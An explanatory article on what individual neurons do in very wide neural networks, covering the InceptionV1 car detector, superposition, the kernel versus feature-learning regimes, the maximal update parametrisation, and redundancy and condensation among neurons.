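# Specialised and Redundant Neurons in Very Wide Neural Networks

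## What is a car-detector neuron, and what could happen to it in a very wide network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "sports car", by passing numbers through many simple units. These units are its neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b, its activity is

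a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activities of the previous layer as input. The width of a layer, written N, is the number of neurons in it. Most image networks are convolutional, so they apply the same neuron, with the same weights, at every position in the picture. Engineers call each of these repeated neurons a channel, and the width is the number of channels, however many positions each one covers.

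The network's weights start at random values, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts them. At each step, SGD takes a small random batch of labelled examples and computes the loss, L, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. Large networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training examples, and SGD still efficiently finds weights that bring the training error to zero, as Mingard, Valle Peréz and colleagues (2021) point out.

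A very wide network has so many weights that many different settings of them fit the same examples, and what the individual neurons do can differ completely between settings. A layer of ten neurons has to use most of them to recognise cars, dogs and furniture, but a layer of a million does not. SGD could produce a few neurons that each detect one thing while the rest contribute nothing. It could also produce thousands of near-identical car detectors, or a layer in which no single neuron has much to do with cars.

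### How researchers read a neuron

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a car". A specialised neuron is one whose weights or responses track one feature. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually start by running a large collection of photographs through the network and looking at the ones that activate the neuron most. If the top hundred all show cars, the neuron is a candidate car detector.

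That list can mislead, because photographs of cars also contain asphalt, glass and shiny metal, and a neuron that responds to a glossy texture could produce much the same hundred pictures. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) therefore combined several kinds of evidence in *Zoom In*, an essay from the company OpenAI on the inner workings of an image classifier. Their most careful case concerned neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. They generated images from scratch by adjusting pixels to increase a neuron's activity, and got curves, which shows that curves cause the response rather than just accompany it. They also tested the neurons on artificial curves and on rotated photographs. As a photograph turned, one neuron's activity faded while that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. They then worked out from the weights how the network detects curves,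 set the weights of a replacement by hand, and found that it behaved much like the original.

A removal test instead measures how much the network depends on the neuron, by setting the neuron's activity to zero and recording how the output changes. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes such a test on VGG-16, a network that classifies scenes. Zeroing one neuron that responded to snow cut accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%. That is a large effect for one neuron, but far from a collapse, so other neurons must have carried much of the evidence for ski resorts.

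Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one feature, while polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues examined a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images they generated for it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to analyse. If a neuron that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between features.

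### The car detector in InceptionV1

The network was InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a layer named mixed4c, somewhat past the middle of the network, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars, and they could see from its weights how it does so. A convolutional network connects a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next through a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Activity at a position excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The car neuron uses window and wheel features from earlier layers. Windows excite it at the top of the patch of image it covers and wheels excite it at the bottom, which roughly matches the layout of a car.

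The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than containing another car detector. InceptionV1 has many dog detectors because it was trained to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog in ImageNet. Olah and colleagues called this arrangement superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. They proposed that sharing saves neurons for more important work. A layer of N neurons has at most N directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with N, so the layer can represent many features with little interference between them. Cars and dogs are good candidates for sharing because a later layer can still tell which is present, as long as they do not appear in the same picture.

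The essay is early research from 2020, when specialists still disagreed about whether meaningful neurons existed at all. It described its general claims as speculative, and its evidence that the same features form in different networks as anecdotal. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later examined the same network using sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For the layer that holds the curve detectors, the list was eight times as long as the layer is wide. It included additional curve detectors that cannot be found by examining single neurons. The paper also showed that some neurons with no clear interpretation of their own help to represent interpretable features.

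The car detector in InceptionV1's mixed4c layer is real, but it is a single neuron in a network studied at only one width. We cannot tell from InceptionV1 what would have happened to that neuron in a layer a thousand times wider.

### The exchange of 2021

That question came up almost in passing on the discussion forum LessWrong. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, posted there on 6 May 2021, summarised research by Mingard and co-workers on why neural networks do well on examples they have never seen. Part of the argument was that SGD behaves roughly like a random draw from all the weight settings that fit the training data.

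interstice, a pseudonymous commenter, doubted it. The evidence came from simple tasks, and it relied on a mathematical description of infinitely wide networks that the commenter thought unable to capture what SGD does in practice. The fuller case stands in the commenter's earlier post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*; the initials stand for neural tangent kernel and Gaussian process, two such descriptions. In both, the network amounts to a kernel model, that is, a weighted sum of fixed functions:

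f(x) = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + v_Nφ_N(x).

Here each φ is the function one neuron computes from its random starting weights, and learning changes only the sum. Each neuron barely changes because, with N neurons contributing, each needs to move by only about 1/N to shift the output. A car detector would therefore have to exist before training began, which is extremely unlikely for any complex function.

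In the discussion under the May post, the critic said that some networks trained by SGD develop a car-detector neuron and can fit the data with relatively few neurons of that kind. A kernel model, in the critic's account, has to approximate the detector with a huge linear combination of random functions, tuned so that the sum acts like a car detector on the training images. The critic expected this approximation to be more fragile on new images, but admitted that this was conjecture.

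A participant who wrote as one of the researchers behind the disputed work replied that learning features allows a network to be smaller but does not make it generalise better. On this view, if a network is only just wide enough to represent the function it needs, freezing its early layers at random values and training only the last one will fail, because the random neurons do not supply the right features. If the frozen layers are wide enough, training will succeed, because some combination of their many random functions will work. Ordinary networks have to learn features because they are too narrow to work without them. An ImageNet picture comes to about 200,000 numbers (3 × 256 × 256), and the layers of ResNet18, a standard image network, are at least a hundred times narrower than that.

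The participant concluded from this that if a very wide kernel model uses a huge combination of random functions, SGD in a very wide network is probably doing the same, unless it learns a few car detectors and "the rest are completely redundant". The participant also concluded that car detectors should appear in narrower networks, whether SGD or some other method sets the weights.

Neither side had looked inside a very wide network to check, and both called their positions conjecture. The critic's argument is sound for networks in the kernel regime, where each neuron barely moves from its random start during training. The reply also depends on SGD in a very wide network ending up in that regime, and the critic had already pointed to Greg Yang's mathematical work on infinitely wide networks whose neurons do change. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural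 networks*, which Mingard later co-wrote with Göring, London and colleagues, states that neural networks sometimes outperform kernel methods by orders of magnitude, and that the advantage comes from adapting their hidden representations to the data. This favours the critic on whether features matter, but it leaves open what happens to single neurons, since a whole layer can adapt without any one neuron becoming a car detector.

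The expectation about narrow networks is also hard to reconcile with InceptionV1. If features share neurons because neurons are scarce, as Olah and colleagues proposed, then a narrower layer should have *fewer* clean detectors. Both ideas could hold, but at different widths. A layer with too few neurons has to use some neurons for several features, and a layer with about as many neurons as features could give each feature its own. In a still wider layer, neither argument requires the extra neurons to do anything in particular.

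### Three outcomes in a layer of 1,000 neurons

The participant's phrase "completely redundant" covers several different conditions. An idle neuron contributes nothing to the output, or nothing specific to the task. A copy computes the same function of the input as another neuron, up to scale. The curve detectors are not copies of one another, since each responds to a different orientation. More generally, a neuron is redundant if one can reconstruct its activity from the other neurons in its layer. It is removable if deleting it changes the network's output little, whether or not it is redundant.

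A very wide network could then have a few car detectors and leave the other neurons idle, have many copies of the detector, or use a distributed code, in which the feature can be read only from a weighted combination of many neurons. Real layers may mix these outcomes, but the pure cases are easiest to show with numbers.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, and the next layer computes a car signal by multiplying each neuron's activity by an output weight and adding the results. The signal should be 1 when the picture contains a car and, on average, 0 when it does not. With a single detector, one neuron has activity 1 for cars and output weight 1, and the other 999 have output weight 0. If all 1,000 neurons are copies of the detector, each has activity 1 for cars and output weight 1/1,000.

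Suppose that in the distributed code, a car raises the activity of each of the 1,000 neurons by 0.1. Each neuron's activity also varies from picture to picture for reasons unrelated to cars, independently of the other neurons and with a standard deviation of 1. If every neuron has an output weight of 0.01, a car adds 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 to the weighted sum. The unrelated variation largely cancels, leaving the sum with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32. If half the pictures contain cars and the variation follows a bell curve, a guess based on one neuron is right about 52% of the time, compared with about 94% for a guess based on the weighted sum.

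| Outcome | Car signal after removing one neuron | What inspection of single neurons shows |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, 999 idle neurons | 0 if it was the detector, otherwise still 1 | One clear car detector among 999 neurons with no role in detecting cars |
| 1,000 copies | 0.999 | A clear car detector every time |
| Distributed code | 0.999 on average | No car detector anywhere |

Each method of reading neurons can mislead a researcher here. Someone who inspects 50 neurons chosen at random has only a 5% chance of finding the single detector, and would probably report that the layer has none. With the copies, the same researcher would find a perfect car detector on the first try and might think it vital to the network, although deleting it changes almost nothing. In the distributed code, the images that most strongly activate any one neuron would look unrelated, and the researcher could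 easily conclude that the layer does not detect cars, although it identifies them rather well.

Removing neurons one at a time does not distinguish the copies from the distributed code, since the signal falls to 0.999 in both. The mean loss over all 1,000 possible removals does not distinguish even the single detector from the other cases, since it is 0.001 in every row of the table. With a single detector, one removal destroys the whole signal and the other 999 have no effect.

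Deleting a random half of the layer shows how the three cases differ. A single detector has an even chance of surviving, and if it is deleted, the car signal disappears. With copies of the detector, the signal falls to exactly 0.5, and doubling the remaining output weights restores it to 1 with nothing lost, because every deleted neuron was redundant. In the distributed code, doubling the weights also restores the average signal to 1, but fewer neurons are left to cancel the unrelated variation, so the share of correct guesses drops from about 94% to about 87%. Any one of those neurons could be removed on its own with little effect, but none was redundant, because each carried a little evidence about cars that the others did not.

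## Can individual neurons change when a layer is very wide?

Training can turn a neuron into a car detector only by moving it a long way from its random start. If every neuron in a very wide layer barely moves, training can't produce even one detector, let alone a thousand copies. Unless a neuron happens to start out as a detector, the layer can represent cars only through the distributed code. How far the neurons move depends on the width and on three other choices the network's designer makes: the factor that multiplies the sum of the neurons' contributions, the step size of SGD, and the size of the random starting weights. With ordinary starting weights, the combination of factor and step size determines whether a neuron in an extremely wide layer moves at all.

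### How far one training step moves a neuron

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and a single output. Neuron i has activity aᵢ and output weight vᵢ, and the output is

f(x) = s × (v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v_N a_N),

where s is the scale factor. The weights start at random values of order 1, meaning that their typical size does not depend on N, and about half of the output weights are negative.

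The network needs a scale factor s because the sum grows with N. At the start of training, positive and negative terms largely cancel, so N terms of order 1 add up to only about √N. Setting s = 1/√N therefore gives an initial output of order 1 at any width.

Now let SGD take one step on one example. A neuron affects the loss only through its term in the output, s × vᵢaᵢ, so the gradient for its input weights contains the factor s × vᵢ. Leaving out everything that does not depend on N, the step changes the neuron's activity by

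Δaᵢ ≈ η × s × vᵢ,

with the same sign in front for every neuron. This in turn changes the neuron's term in the output by s × vᵢ × Δaᵢ, or η × s² × vᵢ². A square is never negative, so these changes do not cancel as the starting values did. They all shift the output in the same direction, by a total of about η × s² × N. The step also changes the output weights, which adds a shift of the same order.

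For a layer of N = 10,000 neurons, the two formulas give these sizes:

| Scale factor s | Step size η | Change in one neuron's activity (η × s) | Change in the output (η × s² × N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√N = 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1/√N = 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1/N = 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1/N = 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

With s = 1/√N and a step size of 1, a neuron's activity changes by a hundredth of its typical size. Its term in the output changes by 0.01 × 0.01, which is the 1/N of the LessWrong argument, and the changes from all 10,000 neurons add up to 1. A step size of 100 would move the neurons further, but the output would jump by 100 in a single step and training would break down. With s = 1/N and a step size raised to compensate, each neuron changes by as much as its typical starting activity, while the output still changes by 1.

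Yang and Hu (2020) derived both cases in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. The 1/N scaling also makes the starting output small, only about 0.01 at this width, and it shrinks to zero as the layer grows. Yang and Hu proved that, in the infinite-width limit, the starting output is zero under every scaling they studied in which neurons keep changing.

Under *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, the commenter johnswentworth objected that one step is not a whole training run. In reply, interstice said that the 1/√N result holds after arbitrarily many steps. This is correct if the number of steps stays fixed as the width grows, the case Yang and Hu analysed. Yang and Hu also mention a simplified model in which large step sizes take a network out of the kernel regime after a time that grows with the logarithm of the width.

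### The neural tangent kernel

If the neurons barely move, a short formula describes the whole of training. For two inputs x and x′, let

K(x, x′) = the sum, over all weights w, of ∂f(x)/∂w × ∂f(x′)/∂w.

This is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on one picture, such as a photograph of a red car, changes the network's output for another, such as a photograph of a blue car. After a step on x′, the output for x changes by −η × K(x, x′) × L′, where L′ is the rate at which the loss rises with the output for x′.

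In a network of ordinary size, K changes as the weights change. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that with 1/√N scaling, K approaches a fixed function as the width grows and stays there throughout training. A training step changes the output through the change in activities multiplied by the old output weights, the old activities multiplied by the change in output weights, and the product of the two changes. With 10,000 neurons, the first two each shift the output by about 1, but the third shifts it by only about 0.01. Without that third term, the output is linear in the weight changes, so K stays fixed and the network is a kernel model. Lénaïc Chizat and co-workers called this lazy training.

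This is why interstice held that a car detector would have to exist before training. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, a neuron that responds about equally to cars and cats before training still does after training, to within about 1%.

The consequence is easiest to see when a network moves from one task to another. Engineers routinely train an image network on a large collection, keep its hidden layers, and train a new output layer for a different task. How well this works depends on which pictures the hidden layer treats as similar, and one can measure that with the feature kernel,

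F(x, x′) = (1/N) × (a₁(x)a₁(x′) + … + a_N(x)a_N(x′)).

With 1/√N scaling, training does not change F in the limit as N goes to infinity. Yang and Hu therefore concluded that training on the first task gives no advantage over a fresh random layer, and they proved that this also holds when SGD adjusts the whole network on the second task. Since this kind of transfer works well in practice, the kernel limit leaves out something that real networks do.

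### Could the features lie in combinations of neurons?

johnswentworth accepted the mathematics but doubted the conclusion. Researchers who study trained networks often look at weighted combinations of neurons, for example those that principal component analysis (PCA) picks out because the layer's activity varies most along them. If a feature lies in a combination, single neurons could stay almost still while the feature forms.

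The example of 10,000 neurons shows how small changes can add up. Consider a weighted sum of the activities, with weights of about 0.01 each, so that their squares add up to 1. If the signs of the weights are random, the sum typically starts at about 1. A training step changes each activity by about 0.01, but these changes mostly cancel in the sum, which moves by only 0.01. If the signs are instead chosen to match the changes, all 10,000 terms add up, and the sum moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, as much as its starting value.

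The objection is partly right, and interstice conceded that some combinations do move by order 1. In the known examples, the weights follow the derivative of the output with respect to each neuron. Almost all other combinations stay fixed, and interstice suspected, without a proof, that the known examples account for all the movement. If that is correct, a network trained to recognise cars gains a car direction in its hidden layer only because the output already depends on the layer along that direction, and it does not gain a wheel detector that it could reuse for lorries.

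The tangent kernel also stays fixed, so a second task gains very little from the combinations that moved. Training on the first task only changes the second task's starting point. As interstice explained, this helps only if eyes correlate with the output in the same way in both tasks, not just if both tasks involve eyes. Reversing the sign of the second task's labels would make a helpful starting point harmful.

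PCA would not easily find the moving combination either. The list of 10,000 activities has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of about 100, while the change has a length of about 1. johnswentworth asked for someone to inspect a kernel model with the usual tools, and Yang and Hu had done something similar. They plotted the two main PCA components of a network's internal representations of US cities and states. The points were scattered essentially at random in the kernel limit, but in their feature-learning networks the cities separated from the states, more clearly as the width increased.

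### The limit in which neurons keep changing

Those networks used a scaling that Yang and Hu designed to keep every layer learning at any width. They considered all schemes that multiply each layer's weights, their starting size and the step size by powers of N. Some schemes make the activities or outputs grow without bound, and others leave the output unchanged. They proved that every remaining scheme leads at infinite width to either the kernel regime or feature learning, but not both. The proof assumes one of two smooth activation functions, one of which can approximate max(0, ·) as closely as desired.

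The default settings of PyTorch, a widely used software library, fall on the kernel side. With those settings the step size has to shrink in proportion to 1/N to keep the output from blowing up, and the neurons' changes then vanish as the layer grows. Yang and Hu's alternative is the maximal update parametrisation, or µP. SGD adjusts a set of numbers w, which start at random with a typical size of 1/√N, and the network computes its actual weights W from them:

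- W = √N × w in the first layer,
- W = w in the middle layers,
- W = w/√N in the output layer.

Under µP, the step size does not depend on N. In a network with one hidden layer, µP is equivalent to the 1/N scaling with a larger step size. In a deeper network, µP is the only scheme in this family that both lets SGD change every layer as much as possible without a blow-up and preserves the full influence of the initial output weights on learning.

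An infinitely wide network can still learn features because each neuron's activity changes by order 1, however many neurons there are. The network stays predictable because, at any point in training, the activities in a wide layer look like independent draws from a common distribution. SGD changes that distribution, and Yang and Hu compute the infinite network by tracking the distribution from step to step instead of each neuron.

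If training turns one neuron in 1,000 into a car detector, a layer of a million neurons will contain about 1,000 car detectors. They need not be identical, because neurons drawn from the same distribution can differ. A layer with exactly one detector and 999,999 idle neurons does not fit this limit, because each neuron contributes only about one millionth of the output.

Yang and Hu tested the limit on Word2Vec, a method in which a small network learns to predict a word from the words around it. The hidden layer's activities for a word serve as its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. To test the embeddings, they took the list for "man", subtracted "woman", added "queen", and checked whether the closest match was "king". The training text came from Wikipedia: a set called text8 with 100 million characters, and a larger one called fil9. These are the shares of analogies the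 networks completed correctly:

| Training text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Infinite width, µP | Infinite width, kernel regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% | 0.0% |
| fil9 | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% | 0.0% |

The kernel network scores zero because its embeddings remain random, so on text8 it chooses at random from about 71,000 words. With µP, the score rises with width and approaches the infinite network's score.

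Yang and Hu obtained similar results on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. In their test, a network sees one example of each of five characters and then has to recognise new examples of them. The infinite µP network reached 66.42% accuracy, and one with only 32 neurons reached 66.21%. The best kernel network reached 47.82%.

These experiments show that an infinitely wide layer can learn useful features, but they are weak evidence about single neurons. For most networks, the computation needed to find the exact limit grows exponentially with the number of training steps, so Yang and Hu used linear networks, whose neurons have no threshold. In the infinite Word2Vec network, every neuron's response to a word is a weighted sum of that neuron's own random starting values, and the weighting is the same for all neurons. The distinction between cities and states is therefore spread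 across the whole layer, much as in a distributed code, and training does not produce a special group of city neurons.

### Layers with a few large neurons

A designer can also give up the assumption that all neurons count equally. Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2025), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, analysed a layer in which neuron j has its own fixed scale λⱼ, and its term in the output carries the factor √λⱼ in place of s. The scales add up to 1 and combine an equal part with an unequal part:

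λⱼ = γ/N + (1 − γ) × pⱼ.

Here p₁, p₂, p₃, … are shares that never increase along the list, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ = 1, every neuron has the factor 1/√N and the layer is in the kernel regime. When γ is below 1, the neurons at the front of the list keep a substantial scale however wide the layer becomes.

How far a neuron moves depends on its scale, because the gradient for its input weights contains the factor √λⱼ. In a linear network, Caron and colleagues proved that the total movement along the directions present in the data is exactly proportional to √λⱼ. For other networks, they proved an upper limit that contains the same factor. Suppose N = 10,000, γ = 0.5, and the shares are pⱼ = 6/(π²j²), one of the examples in the paper. Then √λⱼ is about 0.55 for the first neuron, 0.056 for the tenth and 0.007 for the thousandth. In a linear network, the first neuron therefore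 moves about 10 times as far as the tenth and 78 times as far as the thousandth.

Features in this layer change at infinite width if γ is below 1, but not if γ = 1. For the linear case, Caron and colleagues proved that a layer with 1/N scaling also learns features, but each neuron's contribution vanishes as N grows, whereas under unequal scaling the large neurons keep a contribution that does not vanish. If γ is also above 0, the many small neurons together behave much like a kernel model, which guarantees that a sufficiently wide network fits its training data.

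This is close to what the LessWrong participant imagined, with a few neurons that learn and many that do not. However, the neurons that do not learn still help to fit the data, and the designer chooses before training which neurons can learn. The result therefore shows that an extremely wide layer can contain a few important neurons, but not that SGD would produce them if all neurons started with equal scales.

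In experiments with 2,000 neurons, the benefit of unequal scales depended on the task. When a single neuron had generated the labels, all the networks fitted their 100 training examples almost perfectly, but those with unequal scales did much better on new examples than the equal-scale network or one with PyTorch's standard initialisation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR, two sets of small photographs, the equal-scale network had the best accuracy before the researchers removed any neurons. For CIFAR, one likely reason is that the pictures had already passed through a trained ResNet-18, which supplied useful features from the start, but this cannot explain the MNIST result. Caron and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of feature learning requires only that features change, not that they become more useful.

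### Which regime describes networks in practice?

Most evidence places image and language networks, which have finite widths, outside the kernel regime. interstice described a study that compared the solutions SGD found for networks of ordinary width with the solutions given by their tangent kernels. The kernel solutions were less accurate by 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet. The gap was smaller for much wider networks but did not disappear. Engineers also tend to make networks deeper as they make them wider, but interstice noted that a network approaches the kernel limit only if its depth becomes small relative to its width.

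Yang and Hu likewise stress that their result on the default settings concerns the infinite limit and does not contradict the feature learning seen in ordinary networks. Still, a drift toward the limiting behaviour does appear at practical widths. When Caron and colleagues widened a network from 1,024 to 4,096 neurons, the best step size became smaller with PyTorch's default settings but stayed the same with their unequal scaling.

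*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of the feature-learning limit at realistic sizes. It compared the losses, outputs on individual test examples and internal representations of µP networks of many widths. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small pictures, widening the networks beyond about 128 channels made little difference. The threshold was a width of about 512 for four passes through ImageNet and about 4,000 for a language model trained on the text collection Wikitext-103. These widths are within the range that engineers use, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288. Networks with the scaling that leads to the kernel regime did not show the same agreement across widths.

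They also plotted the distribution of the neurons' inputs (the weighted sums before the threshold) in a late part of the image network. Before training, the distribution followed a bell curve at every width. After training on CIFAR-5m, it had shifted and no longer fitted a bell curve, but its shape was nearly the same across widths. In the kernel regime, it would have stayed almost unchanged in the widest networks, so these neurons changed by an amount that did not shrink with width. In the language model, the distribution also changed but stayed close to a bell curve. The plots pool all the neurons in a layer, so they cannot show whether any of them detects cars.

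The agreement also weakens as training goes on. On ImageNet and text, narrower networks fell behind wider ones, and the width needed to match the limit grew with training time. When the researchers trained repeatedly on a smaller set of pictures, the training losses did not converge across widths, even at the largest widths they tried.

Part of the performance gap between narrow and wide networks comes from chance, because a narrow network depends more on its random starting weights. Vyas and colleagues removed this part by averaging the outputs of many narrow networks with different starting weights. The averages still did worse than a single wide network trained on fresh data. The extra neurons in the wide layers therefore did more than cancel random variation, which is all they could do if a wide layer were just several independently trained narrow layers side by side.

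## Does a very wide layer have to contain copies of the same neuron?

In the feature-learning regime, a layer can gain car detectors at any width, but a task has only a limited number of useful features. Suppose there are K = 100 of them, and each neuron either represents one feature or is idle. If I of the layer's N neurons are idle, each feature has (N − I)/K neurons on average. With a million neurons and none idle, that is 10,000 neurons per feature. If no feature has more than ten neurons, at least 999,000 neurons (99.9%) are idle. As N grows and K stays fixed, either the number of neurons per feature grows without limit or the idle share approaches one.

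This argument assumes that K is fixed and that each neuron belongs to one feature. A wider layer could instead represent more features, such as particular models of car, so that K grows with N. Its neurons could also form a continuum, with each responding slightly differently. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 resemble a coarse continuum of orientations, and a wider layer could add detectors for the angles in between.

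Neurons that vary along a continuum are not copies of one another, but they can still be redundant. On a training set of n examples, each neuron's activities form a list of n numbers, and at most n such lists can be linearly independent. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 neurons, the activities of at least 9,000 neurons on those examples are therefore exact weighted sums of the activities of the rest. This relationship may not hold on new examples. The bound also does not imply any redundancy in networks trained on ImageNet, because the dataset's more than one million photographs far outnumber the neurons in a layer.

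A large number of neurons can also force some of them to be nearly alike, but only when they have few inputs. A neuron with one input has two weights, including its constant, so its direction is an angle on a circle. If the circle is divided into 360 one-degree slices, at least one slice must contain three or more of 1,000 neurons. With 100 inputs, more than 10²⁹ directions can all be at least 30 degrees apart, so width alone does not force a layer of practical size to contain copies. If such a layer has copies, training must have brought those neurons together.

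### A layer as a distribution of neurons

The mean-field picture makes the continuum precise. As *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) explains, one can describe an infinitely wide layer by a probability distribution ρ over the weights a neuron may have. With the 1/N scaling, the output is the average of the neurons' contributions, which at infinite width becomes

f(x) = ∫ v × max(0, w·x) dρ(v, w),

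where w is the list of a neuron's input weights, w·x is its weighted sum of the inputs, and v is its output weight. From here on, w includes the constant b, as the weight of an extra input that is always 1. A real layer of N neurons corresponds to a distribution that gives each of its neurons probability 1/N.

If a fraction p of the distribution represents a feature, about pN neurons in a layer of N will represent it. With p = 0.001, a layer of 1,000 neurons has one such neuron on average, but if the neurons are independent draws, the chance of having none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A narrow layer can therefore miss a rare feature by chance, while a wide one almost certainly has many neurons that represent it.

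A very wide layer contains exact copies of a neuron if ρ, the distribution of its neurons' weights, concentrates probability on single points, but no two neurons are identical if ρ is a smooth density. Random starting weights give a smooth density, so the neurons start out spread over a continuous range of weights.

Training cannot turn neurons that start out different into exact copies in a finite time if the activation function is smooth. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* for gradient flow, an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps. Two neurons with the same weights receive the same gradient and stay identical, but different neurons can only approach each other, so in practice the copies in such a network are only very close matches.

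### How two neurons can do the work of one

The function max(0, ·) is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Two ReLU neurons whose input weights point in the same direction are exact copies, even if their weights differ in size. For any positive number α, max(0, αz) = α × max(0, z), so

v₁ max(0, αw·x) + v₂ max(0, w·x) = (αv₁ + v₂) max(0, w·x).

With α = 3, v₁ = 2 and v₂ = −1, a single neuron with output weight 5 can replace both without changing the output for any input. For tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1, this replacement is only approximate unless the neurons' input weights are equal or exactly opposite.

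The replacement also works in reverse. A neuron with output weight 1 can become two neurons with the same input weights as the original and output weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, or 1 and 0. In the last case, the second neuron contributes nothing to the output. The layer's output stays the same as the weights shift gradually from an equal split to 1 and 0, so the loss alone gives no reason to prefer either arrangement.

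Şimşek and colleagues turned the counting argument into a theorem for a teacher–student setup, in which a student network learns from labels made by a fixed teacher. Suppose the teacher has the smallest width that can produce the labels, and only one solution exists at that width, apart from reordering the neurons. Then every neuron in a wider student with zero loss is either a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a group that contributes nothing, because the neurons in the group have the same input weights and their output weights add up to zero. The theorem requires data that cover every possible input and a smooth activation function that meets a technical condition, so it does not apply to ReLU networks.

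They checked the theorem with a teacher of four neurons and 50 students of ten neurons each. All the students reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, and all 500 student neurons fell into the predicted categories. Among the neurons that contributed nothing, 34 had an output weight of zero, and 54 each cancelled out with one other neuron. With a limited set of training examples, a student can also fit the labels in other ways, so a trained image network need not follow this pattern.

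### How small starting weights gather neurons together

Neurons in the same layer often form groups with similar outputs during training. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, call this tendency condensation. It is clearest when training starts from very small random weights.

Let r be the residual for an example, meaning its label minus the network's output. With squared error, and leaving out constant factors, one training step changes a ReLU neuron by

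Δw = η × v × (average of r × x, counting only examples that activate the neuron),

Δv = η × (average of r × max(0, w·x)).

When all the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero and r is close to the label. Each neuron's step then depends almost entirely on its own weights, so every neuron follows the same rule from its own starting point. If that rule has only a few stable directions and the layer has many neurons, as Xu, Zhang and Zhou argue, many neurons must end up pointing the same way.

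The turning is easiest to follow for tanh, which is nearly equal to its input close to zero, so all the neurons receive the same signal g, the average of r × x over the whole training set. Each neuron's input weights have a part along g and a part perpendicular to it. The part along g and the output weight increase each other at every step, so both grow exponentially, while the perpendicular part does not change.

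Suppose all three start at 0.00001 and the part along g grows to 0.01. The sideways part is then a thousandth of the part along g, and the neuron points about 0.06 degrees away from the signal. If all three start at 0.001 instead, the part along g has grown only tenfold when it reaches 0.01, and the neuron is still almost 6 degrees off. Smaller starting weights give the neurons more time to turn before the output becomes large enough to change the residuals.

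Neurons whose output weight becomes negative turn towards −g. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), these are copies of the others with the signs of their input and output weights reversed, so at this stage the layer amounts to a single neuron.

Neurons in a ReLU layer can form several groups even at the start of training, because the signal each neuron receives depends on which examples activate it. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) proved in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* that, in the limit of very small starting weights and step sizes, a network with one hidden layer converges to one of a finite number of functions, however wide it is. The training data determine the directions the neurons' weights can take, and the neurons that receive the strongest signals become important first.

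As these neurons fit part of the labels, the residuals change, and so does the signal. Neurons can then turn towards directions that did not attract them before, and the number of groups usually rises as the error falls. Most of the proofs that Xu, Zhang and Zhou review concern the early gathering, while the evidence for the later increase in groups is mainly experimental.

### Condensation in experiments

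One of those experiments trained 100 ReLU neurons to reproduce a sum of four ReLUs:

f(x) = −σ(x) + σ(2(x + 0.3)) − σ(1.5(x − 0.4)) + σ(0.5(x − 0.8)),

where σ is the ReLU function. The training inputs were evenly spaced between −1 and 1, and the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.0001. During training, the active neurons gathered into a few directions, and the number of directions increased. Some neurons never turned at all. Their output was zero for every training input, so their gradient was also zero. The same layer thus contained groups of near-copies and a set of idle neurons.

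Another experiment trained 1,000 tanh neurons to fit tanh(x) between −15 and 15, which a single neuron can do. By the end of training, the neurons had clustered around two opposite directions, making the layer nearly equivalent to a single neuron. The clusters were tighter when the starting weights were smaller.

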